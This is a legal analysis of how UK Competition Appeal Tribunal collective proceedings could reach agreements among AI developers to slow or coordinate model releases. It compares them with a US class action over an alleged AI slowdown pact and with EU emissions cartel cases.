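# Collective damages claims in the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal over AI industry safety agreements

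## How collective proceedings work and which AI agreements they could reach

Collective proceedings are damages claims that one representative brings for a class of people or businesses who lost money through a breach of competition law. In the United Kingdom, the Competition Appeal Tribunal (the Tribunal), a specialist court with expertise in law, economics, business and accountancy, hears these claims. Since October 2015 the representative has been able to sue for everyone in the class without asking each of them first. Competition law is still the only area of UK law with a statutory procedure of this kind (Davis, Celiktemur and Rudran, *2026 UK Competition Collective Actions Report*).

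Collective proceedings matter for AI because several ideas for making its development safer depend on agreements between competitors. A company that holds back a risky model on its own initiative is making a business decision, but if five rivals promise each other to hold back, competition law applies to their agreement even when the motive is safety. Customers who then wait longer for a model, or pay the same price for a weaker one, may seek damages.

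### The prohibition and who enforces it

The rule they would rely on is section 2 of the Competition Act 1998, which lawyers call the Chapter I prohibition. It bans agreements between businesses that may affect trade in the UK and that have as their object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition there. Decisions of trade associations count too, and so does looser coordination without any contract, so an understanding between executives at a meeting can be enough. Price-fixing is the textbook case. But the section's own list of examples also includes agreements that limit or control production, technical development or investment, and a joint decision to delay an AI model comes uncomfortably close to that wording. (A separate rule, the Chapter II prohibition, deals with a firm that abuses a dominant market position. Most collective claims so far rest on that one.)

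UK competition law is enforced both publicly and privately. In public enforcement, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates and can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, but the fine does not go to the people who overpaid. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills made this point in its impact assessment for *Private Actions in Competition Law* (2013). The CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading, punished infringements with fines, so the people harmed had to sue for compensation. The Office also had a limited budget and chose its cases by priority, which left some breaches alone. A private claimant can sue without the CMA's permission, even over conduct the CMA has never looked at. The same agreement can lead to both a fine and a damages claim.

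A private damages claim is easier to prove when a competition authority has already found an infringement. In this kind of claim, called a follow-on claim, the claimant has to prove only that the infringement caused a loss and how large the loss was. In a standalone claim, the claimant must also prove the infringement, usually with internal documents and expert economists. Section 47A of the Competition Act 1998 allows both, since it covers "an infringement decision or an alleged infringement". As long as the CMA has issued no infringement decision about an AI safety agreement, any damages claim over one has to be standalone.

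### From football shirts to opt-out claims

A standalone collective claim was impossible before 2015. Under the earlier version of section 47B of the Competition Act 1998, a group claim had to follow on from an existing infringement decision. Only a body that ministers had specified could bring one, and only on behalf of named consumers.

The Consumers' Association (Which?) used this procedure against the retailer JJB Sports. In 2003 the Office of Fair Trading had fined seven companies, including JJB, more than £16 million for fixing the price of replica football shirts, according to the New Law Journal (2008). The infringement had therefore been established before Which? filed its claim in March 2007. The claim covered about 130 named consumers, who had bought Manchester United or England shirts in 2000 and 2001, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Notice of a Claim for Damages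 Under Section 47B*. Which? asked for compensation for each shirt, plus a punitive or restitutionary sum of 25% of JJB's relevant turnover.

More buyers joined later, but Deborah Prince, then head of legal affairs at Which?, wrote in a letter to the *Law Gazette* that participants numbered only in the hundreds, out of an estimated two million consumers affected by the price-fixing. She blamed the years that had passed since the overcharge and the small sum each person stood to get. The parties settled in January 2008. Those who had joined got £20 each, other buyers could claim £10 by taking the shirt or proof of purchase to a JJB branch, and JJB agreed to pay the reasonable costs of Which?, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal recorded in a later ruling on those costs.

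Paying £20 each to a thousand participants would have cost JJB £20,000. If the law had automatically included all two million buyers in the claim, even £10 each would have cost it £20 million.

When the government consulted on reform in 2012, respondents cited the JJB case as proof that the opt-in procedure did not work, but they split about evenly on whether an opt-out procedure was the answer. The Department went ahead with one anyway. Its response, also entitled *Private Actions in Competition Law* (2013), promised safeguards against the American-style litigation that critics feared. A judge would have to approve each claim before it went forward. Damages would not be tripled, lawyers could not charge contingency fees, and the loser would still pay the winner's costs. The government also refused to presume that a cartel causes loss, so claimants still have to prove it.

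Parliament enacted the reform in Schedule 8 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and the main provisions are now in the Competition Act 1998. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2017) summarised three changes in its judgment on the first application under the new rules, a claim about mobility scooters. The Tribunal could now hear all private competition claims, not only follow-on claims. A representative could sue for a defined class on an opt-in or opt-out basis, and the Tribunal could approve a settlement for the whole class.

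| Section | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 47A | The basic right of anyone who has suffered loss to claim in the Tribunal, over a proven or an alleged infringement |
| 47B | Collective proceedings: two or more section 47A claims in one action, with a class representative, on an opt-in or opt-out basis |
| 47C | Damages and costs, including aggregate damages (one sum for the whole class, without assessing each member's loss); no punitive damages |
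| 47D | Injunctions, except in Scottish cases |
| 47E | Time limits for bringing a claim |
| 49A | Settlement for the whole class after the Tribunal has certified the claim |
| 49B | Settlement for the whole class when it has not |

Section 47C rules out the kind of extra award that Which? sought in 2007. An injunction under section 47D could end a safety agreement, so that section deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of damages.

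### The stages of a claim

A claim begins when a would-be class representative files a claim form. The representative need not have lost anything. Consumer bodies and professors have acted as representatives, as have companies and partnerships formed for the purpose. If a defendant is abroad, as most leading AI developers are, the representative may need the Tribunal's permission to serve the papers there. This can be a formality or a serious delay. The Tribunal gave permission for a claim against Apple's American parent company in March 2026. But claims filed in 2022 and 2023 against makers of musical instruments, including Casio and Yamaha, were still waiting for a first hearing in February 2026, apparently because of difficulty serving them. When two would-be representatives want to bring basically the same claim, the Tribunal has to choose between them, as with two competing claims against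 Google over search advertising.

At the next stage, certification, the Tribunal decides whether the claims suit collective treatment, whether the applicant is fit to represent the class, and whether members must opt in or will be included unless they opt out. If the claims and the applicant both qualify, it makes a collective proceedings order. Defendants often argue at the same hearing that the case is hopeless and should end there.

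The representative must then notify the class. In an opt-out claim, class members who live in the UK are included unless they opt out by a set date, while those abroad must opt in. The judgment binds everyone included, even people who never saw the notice. This also benefits defendants, because one judgment or settlement can resolve millions of small claims.

The parties then exchange documents, a step called disclosure. In a case about an AI safety agreement, the representative would presumably ask for drafts of the agreement, minutes of meetings, messages between the companies' staff, and internal schedules for when each model would have been ready. These documents could help prove the infringement, and economists on both sides would use them to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the agreement.

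The case then goes to trial unless the parties settle, and the Tribunal may try one issue before the others. In a claim over a power cable cartel, it first considered whether an overcharge to offshore wind farms could have reached household electricity bills through a government subsidy scheme. The Tribunal found that the overcharge could not have, which removed a large part of the claimed damages. A settlement for the whole class needs the Tribunal's approval. In 2025, the Tribunal approved a £200 million settlement of former ombudsman Walter Merricks's claim against Mastercard over card fees, although the claim's funder opposed it.

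Money recovered for a class does not always reach its members. In the Mastercard case the class had about 44 million members, and the Tribunal heard that perhaps 5% would claim a share. It set aside £100 million for those who did, with payments capped at £70 each. Unclaimed damages from an opt-out trial go to a charity, the Access to Justice Foundation, except for any part the Tribunal lets the representative use for costs.

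Collective proceedings are slow. Davis and colleagues calculated average times for claims filed between 2016 and 2025: 14 months from filing to the first certification hearing, four more to the certification judgment, another 31 to the main trial, and 13 from trial to judgment. These add up to just over five years, though the total is approximate because the later averages rest on few cases. An AI developer facing a claim filed at the end of 2026 could expect a judgment around the beginning of 2032.

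### How far the regime has grown

In its 2013 impact assessment, the government used Canadian experience to forecast an average of only 0.4 collective cases a year, and noted that some experts expected no standalone cases. Davis and colleagues count 49 distinct claims in the ten years to the end of 2025, about twelve times the forecast. Roughly 90% of the caseload was standalone by August 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Opt-out collective actions regime review* (2025).

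That last figure matters most for AI companies because it suggests they could face a realistic claim even without a CMA decision. Most of the regime's cases had no such decision to follow.

Filings have fallen from their peak, though. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/2026* (2026) lists 14 new collective claims in the year to March 2023, then 19, nine and eight in the next three years. Other counts differ because they treat related claims differently. Davis and colleagues merge claims that the same representative files in the same year over the same conduct. Frontier Economics' *UK competition litigation* puts the ten-year total at slightly more than 60. Filings may already be picking up again, as RPC's *CAT Collective Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's update from July, describes a new wave of announced claims, several of them against technology companies.

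Most applicants have got past certification. Of the 34 claims that had reached a certification judgment by the end of 2025, 27 succeeded at least in part. Davis and colleagues put the success rate at about 85%, leaving out two claims that lost to a competing representative. That figure slightly overstates applicants' success, since it includes some claims that failed at first and were certified only after an appeal or a redraft. It is probably also out of date as a guide to the next claim, because the Tribunal refused four of ten applications in calendar 2025 and two of five in the year to March 2026, one of them a claim against salmon producers. RPC also sees a tougher approach to certification. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) explains that the government proposed in July 2026 to raise the threshold further, but not to limit the regime to follow-on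 claims.

Few collective claims have reached a judgment after trial. Representatives lost early cases against BT and several train companies. In October 2025 the academic Rachael Kent won the first damages awarded at trial in a collective claim, against Apple over its App Store commission. The award was up to £1.5 billion, according to press reports, and Apple said it would appeal. In the year to March 2026 the Tribunal gave three trial judgments in collective cases and approved settlements in three.

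Representatives have claimed much larger sums than they have obtained. The government's review cites an estimate by the law firm CMS that opt-out claims were worth about £57 billion in December 2023, up from about £10 billion in 2016. These are the claimants' own valuations. The Mastercard claim started at about £14 billion and settled for £200 million.

An AI safety claim would resemble recent cases in targeting large technology companies, as all five distinct claims from 2025 do (two against Google, one against Amazon, one against Microsoft, and one against Amazon and Apple together). It would be less typical in challenging an agreement. Going by the lists in Davis and colleagues' report, only 17 of the 49 claims are mainly about anticompetitive agreements, and the other 32 are about abuse of dominance. Many of the agreement cases, such as those over trucks, foreign exchange and car shipping,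 followed a regulator's decision against a cartel. Claimants can also challenge an agreement between competitors without such a decision, but they have less experience with this than one might expect from the total of 49 claims.

### Four agreements to test

A "safety agreement" can be anything from swapping research papers to boycotting a competitor, and the legal risk varies accordingly. The four hypothetical agreements below cover most of that range. Each is simplified to one clause, without the definitions and exceptions a real contract would include.

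| Agreement | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Research-sharing agreement | "Each party will send the others its safety research and its reports of safety incidents within 30 days." |
| Common release test | "No party will release a new model until that model has passed the safety tests in Annex A." |
| Agreed slowdown | "For twelve months, no party will train or release a model more capable than its best model at the date of signature." |
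| Joint access refusal | "No party will supply models, computing power or services to a developer that does not follow the safety rules in Annex B." |

The research-sharing agreement as drafted has no obvious losers. Customers get the same models at the same time, and those models may be safer. A complaint would more likely concern other information shared along with the research. An incident report on an unreleased model might reveal when the developer plans to launch it or what it will charge, and a competitor who knows that has less reason to hurry or to cut prices. A small developer whom the others excluded from the exchange might also object if the shared findings proved valuable.

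The harm from the common release test would depend largely on how long it delays a model. If a model passes in a week, nobody has much to complain about, but if it fails and takes six months to fix, consumers go without it for that time, as do businesses that had planned products around it. Smaller developers in the agreement may object to the expense, because the tests might cost them as much as they cost a large developer, with far less revenue to pay for them. A developer outside the agreement could face the same problem if large customers began to insist on the tests.

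An agreed slowdown would affect the most people. Subscribers who pay the same monthly price for last year's model could argue that competition would have produced a better one, and businesses could argue that a better model would have saved them more work. Consumers in the United States have already sued over an alleged agreement of this type. Such losses are small for each person but spread over many people, which is the situation Parliament had in mind when it created opt-out claims. They are also less tangible than the overcharge on a football shirt, because they depend on a comparison with a model that does not exist.

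The joint access refusal reverses this pattern. It may affect only two or three developers, but each could lose its whole business along with its supply of computing power. These firms would have little need for a class representative, because each could sue alone under section 47A for a loss large enough to justify its own lawyers. Each could also ask for an injunction to restore its supply. The firms' customers might have claims too, if they had to switch to a more expensive or worse service. For the companies behind the refusal, an injunction could be a bigger threat than damages, because it would undo the safety measure itself.

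## The American consumer lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown agreement

The closest existing model for a British claim is *Buist v. Anthropic*, an American class action over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Four people who pay for AI chatbots filed it on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), SpaceXAI (Grok) and Google (Gemini). The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

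In early October, Levine (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that all four companies had received the court papers. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later, with a first case conference on 23 December. As of 6 December, there seemed to be no public report of an answer or a ruling, perhaps because the parties had agreed to extend the deadlines, as American litigants often do. The court has therefore tested none of the allegations, although many of the statements the plaintiffs quote are public.

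### The events of July to September 2026

The plaintiffs' account starts with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development (the use of AI to build better AI), and they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs also allege that representatives of the companies have met regularly in a working group since July.

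On the morning of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly, and proposed "industry-wide coordination" between the leading ones. According to the plaintiffs, Amodei added that coordination would let them slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase may prove the most awkward in the essay, because a developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, and that risk keeps them all improving their products. An agreement to slow down together would reduce the risk of being cautious, but it would also remove the competitive pressure that competition law protects.

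Other AI leaders replied the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, reposted the proposal within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "I agree with Dario" and said OpenAI would take the first step in Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

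Two days later Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption from antitrust (competition) law before starting work. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs sued three days later.

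Cartel claims usually depend on secret meetings, and claimants often struggle to find out what happened in them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the plaintiffs in this case have no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and they present this as a strength because, in their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". There is little to dispute about what the executives wrote, so the parties will argue over whether it amounts to an agreement.

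There are reasons to doubt that it does. None of the statements quoted in press accounts specifies how much the companies would slow down, for how long, or who would check, whereas the sample clause for an agreed slowdown sets a twelve-month period and a capability ceiling. The companies will presumably argue that their leaders endorsed an idea and then made their own decisions. The evidence also varies by company. Lehane's confirmation concerned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the reported case against SpaceXAI rests mostly on Musk's three words.

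The plaintiffs answer by drawing on what the executives said about the law. Amodei had written that the government should mediate between the companies or at least enable their discussions, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs reply that no such waiver exists and that no agency has ordered the companies to act together. Stan explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's unwillingness to wait as proof of intent.

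This inference seems hasty. Amodei asked for legal protection for conversations, and companies can talk about safety without agreeing to slow down. Altman made the remark while welcoming a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, as Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press. He may have believed that the planned work was already lawful. Even so, the sequence of events would be uncomfortable to explain to a jury.

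### The loss that subscribers claim

The plaintiffs claim they were overcharged even though the subscription price stayed the same, whereas victims of price-fixing can usually point to a price increase. They argue that the companies sell paid plans as access to their best models and to steady improvements. If the companies agree to improve the models more slowly, subscribers pay the same monthly fee for less than competition would have given them. The plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". In a hypothetical example, if a $20 subscription would have bought a service worth 10% more without the agreement, the subscriber has in effect overpaid by about $2 a month.

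The plaintiffs want to represent a nationwide class of paid subscribers to the four services. The class excludes free users because they have paid nothing that could count as an overcharge, although a slowdown would affect them too.

The plaintiffs bring a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against anticompetitive agreements. They seek damages of three times their loss and an injunction to end the alleged agreement.

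Timing is a serious weakness in the damages claim, as the plaintiffs partly concede. They date the agreement to September 2026, but a model takes months to develop, so a slowdown that began then could not yet have affected the products they were using when they sued. They reply that the agreement has already changed what each company has reason to invest in and release. That argument supports their request for an injunction better than their request for damages, because American law allows an injunction against a threatened loss, while damages require a loss that has already happened.

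An earlier case suggests what the companies may argue. ChatGPT Plus subscribers sued Microsoft over an alleged secret agreement with OpenAI that they said had inflated prices. *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (Amy Miller, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss the claim because the injury was indirect and speculative, or else to send it to arbitration. The objection that the injury is speculative would probably be stronger in *Buist*, where the loss is an improvement that never arrived. Arbitration could hurt the plaintiffs just as much. Where a customer's contract requires it, each customer normally has to bring a separate case before a private arbitrator, and few people would do that over a few dollars a month.

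### What the plaintiffs do not allege

The plaintiffs allege that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, or object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the press that leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful for-profit companies could itself end in catastrophe.

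The plaintiffs have a tactical reason not to dispute the companies' motives. A jury might well believe that Amodei is frightened of AI, and the plaintiffs do not need to persuade it otherwise if the agreement is illegal regardless of motive.

The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This concession gives up little, because American courts generally treat lobbying as lawful even when competitors do it together. But it limits how the plaintiffs can use the July letter, which was a request to the government. The letter may help show why the companies wanted to coordinate, but it is weak evidence that they had agreed to do so.

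### The request for an exemption

By early October 2026, the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This went further than the narrow waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. As the headline indicates, the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt by established companies to protect their position against newcomers.

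That reaction was no surprise. In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already doubted that the companies could honestly want more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). President Trump had also rejected the calls for regulation. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

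Not all of Congress was hostile, however. Earlier in 2026, senators sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but no exemption had become law when the plaintiffs sued in September.

Some critics of the companies' request still want them to talk to each other about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" but offer a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination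 Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Guidance would have done little to stop *Buist*, though. A business review letter covers only the department's own enforcement plans, so private plaintiffs can still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages to the actual loss for some joint ventures if their members notify the authorities. That might help with a research-sharing agreement but probably not with a slowdown, since Congress wrote the Act to encourage joint research and production.

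An American exemption would change only American law. The Chapter I prohibition would still apply to an agreement that restricted competition in the UK, so subscribers there could still bring claims against companies that relied on the exemption, even if it protected those companies from claims by American subscribers.

### How a British claim would differ

Lawyers for a British class could copy much of the story in *Buist*, but they would be working under different rules.

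| | *Buist* in the US federal court | Collective proceedings in the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Three times the proven loss | The proven loss plus interest |
| Who decides the facts | A jury | A specialist panel of three, which gives written reasons |
| Legal costs | Losing plaintiffs rarely pay the defendants' lawyers; winning plaintiffs recover their own lawyers' fees | The loser normally pays much of the winner's costs |
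| Approval of the class | Usually after the plaintiffs have seen many of the defendants' documents | Near the start, before most disclosure |
| Who can claim damages | Direct customers only, under federal law | Direct and indirect customers |
| What the agreement must amount to | A commitment to a common plan | An agreement, or looser coordination |

The most obvious difference is that American courts triple antitrust damages. If a jury put the subscribers' loss at $100 million, the court would award $300 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one defendant, and federal antitrust law would not let that defendant make the others contribute. A company with a weak connection to the agreement, which SpaceXAI may turn out to be, therefore has a strong reason to settle early. In the Tribunal, the same loss would produce an award of $100 million plus interest, and a defendant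 that paid more than its share could seek contributions from the others.

The costs rules affect which claims people bring. American class lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, and if they lose, their clients owe the other side very little. This helps to explain how four subscribers could sue four major technology companies six days after an essay appeared. A British class representative who lost could owe the defendants millions of pounds, and so needs a funder and usually insurance before starting. Funders are unlikely to back a claim over a slowdown that has not yet affected any product. A British claim would more likely come a year or two into an agreement, when claimants could point to delayed models, and it would probably be stronger as a result.

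A jury trial is harder to assess. Jurors might sympathise with companies that say they were trying to prevent a disaster, or they might see four rich companies helping each other. Unlike a jury, the Tribunal's panel would have to explain its decision, and it would spend far more of its time on the economists' evidence. Its decision should therefore be somewhat more predictable, though perhaps no more favourable to the companies.

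*Buist* could fail soonest on proof of an agreement. The plaintiffs will probably have to show that their allegations make an agreement plausible before they can make extensive demands for internal documents. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territory. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the customers had shown little more than similar behavior, which each company might have chosen independently. The *Buist* plaintiffs have much more evidence, since the executives publicly endorsed the same proposal, but endorsing a competitor's essay is not obviously a commitment to act on it. British law may require less, and the next section examines how far public statements can prove an agreement under it.

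Safety arguments may also carry more weight in Britain. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself could be the problem. One expert in the survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that this ruling may prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In the UK, companies can at least argue that safety benefits justify an agreement, because section 9 of the Competition Act 1998 exempts agreements whose benefits meet four conditions.

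A British class could be broader than the American one. Many people use these models through other companies' software, and under American federal law they generally cannot claim damages because they did not buy directly from the developers. The Tribunal can hear claims from indirect buyers, such as the shoppers in the Mastercard class, who said that retailers had passed card fees on to them in higher prices. Arbitration should also be less of an obstacle, because the Arbitration Act 1996 makes arbitration clauses unenforceable against consumers for claims of up to £5,000, far more than a chatbot subscriber is likely to have lost.

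British subscribers cannot rely on the American case for compensation, because the proposed class is limited to the United States and American antitrust law generally does not compensate people for losses in foreign markets. But if *Buist* reaches the exchange of documents, some of the companies' messages and release schedules may become public at trial or in court filings, and a British class representative could use them. A federal statute also allows parties to foreign proceedings to ask American courts for evidence held in the United States, where all four defendants are based.

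## Proving that an AI agreement broke UK competition law

Without an infringement decision to rely on, a class representative must prove that the companies coordinated their behaviour, that the coordination had the object or effect of restricting competition in the UK, and that it had a close enough connection with the UK for the Chapter I prohibition to apply. If the companies argue that the agreement qualifies for the section 9 exemption, they must prove that it does.

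The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, as in other civil cases, so the Tribunal must decide whether the infringement more likely than not occurred. A signed contract helps but is not essential. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a court often has to infer a cartel from coincidences and fragments of evidence that have no other plausible explanation.

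EU cases like this one still matter in the UK. Under section 60A of the Competition Act 1998, UK courts must generally follow the principles the EU courts had laid down by the end of 2020, although they may depart from them for certain reasons. They must also take account of decisions the European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, made before that date. Later EU decisions are at most persuasive. Because UK courts still rely on EU principles, academic work on EU law is useful too. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101, the EU rule on which Parliament modelled the Chapter I prohibition.

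### When talk becomes coordination

Under the CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), two or more businesses have an agreement once they express a shared will to cooperate. Hua and Belfield explain that this is so even if they never carry it out. Developers could therefore infringe the prohibition on the day they agreed to a slowdown, before anyone had stopped a training run, although nobody would yet have lost money.

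A claimant who cannot prove even a loose agreement can try to prove a concerted practice, in which competitors "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". This requires some contact between the companies, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. An outsider would struggle to prove the link, but if a company knowingly receives a competitor's sensitive plans and stays in the market, the Tribunal will presume that the company took them into account.

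Staying silent at a meeting can therefore be enough to break competition law. For example, a developer might tell a safety working group that it will probably hold its next model back until the spring. If the other developers say nothing, each leaves knowing that it has a few more months. According to the CMA, a company in this position should object at once, leave if the discussion continues, make sure that everyone understands why, and have its objection recorded in the minutes. Reporting the contact to the authorities is also effective. One meeting can be enough for an infringement. The Tribunal upheld a decision against the tank maker Balmoral over information that competitors exchanged on a single day in July 2012.

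The prohibition covers any body that offers goods or services on a market, including a non-profit. Hua and Belfield think it would probably cover the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association whose partners include the largest Western technology companies. If an industry body adopts a rule for its members, a claimant can challenge the body's decision without proving what each member agreed. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in 2026 could face such a challenge if it set limits on its members' models.

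Companies can also coordinate in public. The CMA gives the example of a chief executive who tells investors that her industry needs higher prices and that she would follow any increase her competitors announced. The CMA says this could be an invitation to collude. If competitors make similar statements, or act as if they had accepted the invitation, this may amount to a concerted practice.

The exchange at the centre of *Buist v. Anthropic* has a similar structure. A British claimant would call Amodei's essay the invitation and each endorsement by a competitor's leader an acceptance. Musk's "Dario is right" could therefore be more of a problem for SpaceXAI in the Tribunal than in California, because it shows that he read the proposal and welcomed it instead of distancing his company from it.

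The executive in the CMA's example, however, sells a uniform product, so competitors can learn exactly what to do from a few words about its price. The CMA is most suspicious of specific statements about existing, fairly standard products. "Slower" is much less useful to a competitor than "five per cent more from March". Without a date, a capability limit or a visible change in anyone's releases, the September statements would probably not prove a concerted practice at trial. They might well be enough to start a claim, though, and its outcome could then depend on the records of the companies' working group.

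Companies take a bigger risk when they make their plans depend on what competitors do, and the CMA advises them not to. For example, "We will delay our next model if the other leading developers delay theirs" looks like an offer, whereas "We will delay our next model until we have fixed this fault" describes a company's own decision.

European precedents on public announcements give some support to both claimants and defendants. In its *Container Shipping* case, the Commission took the preliminary view that shipping lines had infringed EU law by announcing future price increases, even though it had found no direct contact between them. The companies then promised to change their announcements, and the Commission closed the case in 2016 without finding an infringement. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice overturned most of a decision against producers who had announced similar prices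 at similar times. It held that parallel behaviour proves collusion only if there is no other plausible explanation, and economic experts had found others.

Developers therefore remain free to watch each other and respond. If one publishes evidence that its new model can help people make biological weapons and delays the release, a second may run the same test and delay too. Two delays in the same month would not prove an agreement, because the published evidence explains them. That explanation would be less convincing if the two companies' safety teams had discussed release dates the week before.

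OpenAI's "Assist Clause" shows how a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Hua and Belfield concluded that the promise falls outside the prohibition if it is truly unilateral. But if competitors published matching clauses, a regulator might see the exchange as a way of reaching a common understanding. They advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to do the same. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, adds that although a company can stop competing by itself, it can hardly assist a competitor without that competitor's agreement.

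### Restriction by object or by effect

After proving coordination, the claimant has to show that the coordination restricted competition. The cheaper way is to prove a restriction by object, which means the agreement is so harmful by nature that the claimant need not prove its actual effects on competition. Price-fixing and limits on output are the standard examples. The claimant still has to prove loss to recover damages, but avoids a long argument between economists over whether there was an infringement.

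To decide whether an agreement restricts competition by object, the Tribunal would look at its content, its objectives, and its legal and economic context. Case law suggests that AI developers would gain little by stressing their objective. In *BIDS* (2008), Irish beef processors planned to reduce the industry's excess capacity by having the companies that stayed in business pay others to leave. The plan had government support and was meant to rescue a struggling industry. The Court of Justice nevertheless treated it as a restriction by object, and held that its legitimate aims could be considered only under the exemption.

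Developers have a better argument if the agreement improves competition. The CMA accepts that proven benefits to competition can rule out a restriction by object when they are relevant, specific to the agreement, and large enough to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful enough to competition to be one. A shared testing method that helped small developers win customers' trust might qualify. A lower risk of catastrophe is not a benefit to competition, so developers would probably have to rely on the exemption for it.

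If there is no restriction by object, the claimant must prove a restriction by effect, which means showing that price, output, quality, variety or innovation is noticeably worse than it would have been without the agreement. Probable effects count as well as actual ones. The companies generally need a large share of the market for the agreement to have such effects, because otherwise customers can turn to someone else. For joint research, Hua and Belfield suggest that a combined share above roughly 40–50% may start to cause concern. The leading AI developers together might well exceed that, depending on how the Tribunal defined the market. A general chatbot, a coding agent and a model that businesses build into their own software may not all belong to the same market.

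### The truck and car emissions cartels

Two European Commission decisions about exhaust technology are the nearest precedents for an agreement to hold back AI. In the older one, from July 2016, the Commission fined the truck makers Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF a total of €2.93 billion (*Commission fines truck producers €2.93 billion for participating in a cartel*, 2016). MAN had also taken part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All five admitted their involvement and settled. Scania did not settle, and the Commission fined it €881 million, according to Pinsent Masons' *Commission fines Scania €881 million for participation in cartel*. That brought the total to about €3.8 billion.

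The truck makers' cartel lasted from 1997 to 2011. EUbusiness reported that at first senior managers met to coordinate, sometimes on the fringes of trade fairs. The companies coordinated list prices and when they would introduce the technology needed to meet successive European emissions standards, and they agreed to pass the cost of cleaner engines on to customers. The trucksales article *Commission fines truck makers 2.93 billion* noted that they were not trying to evade those standards. A manufacturer could have competed by selling cleaner trucks before the legal deadline, but the companies removed the risk that a rival would do so.

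The trucks decision supports the argument that a coordinated launch date can form part of a serious infringement. But the Commission treated the timing, the prices and the pass-on of costs as one cartel, so the decision does not show that coordinating a launch date would be enough on its own. It is also hard to know what the fine for timing alone would have been.

The car emissions decision of July 2021 fills much of that gap, because it involved no price-fixing. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly, or go further between refills. Between June 2009 and October 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use.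 The Commission concluded that they had "colluded to avoid competition on cleaning better than what is required by law" (quoted by DieselNet).

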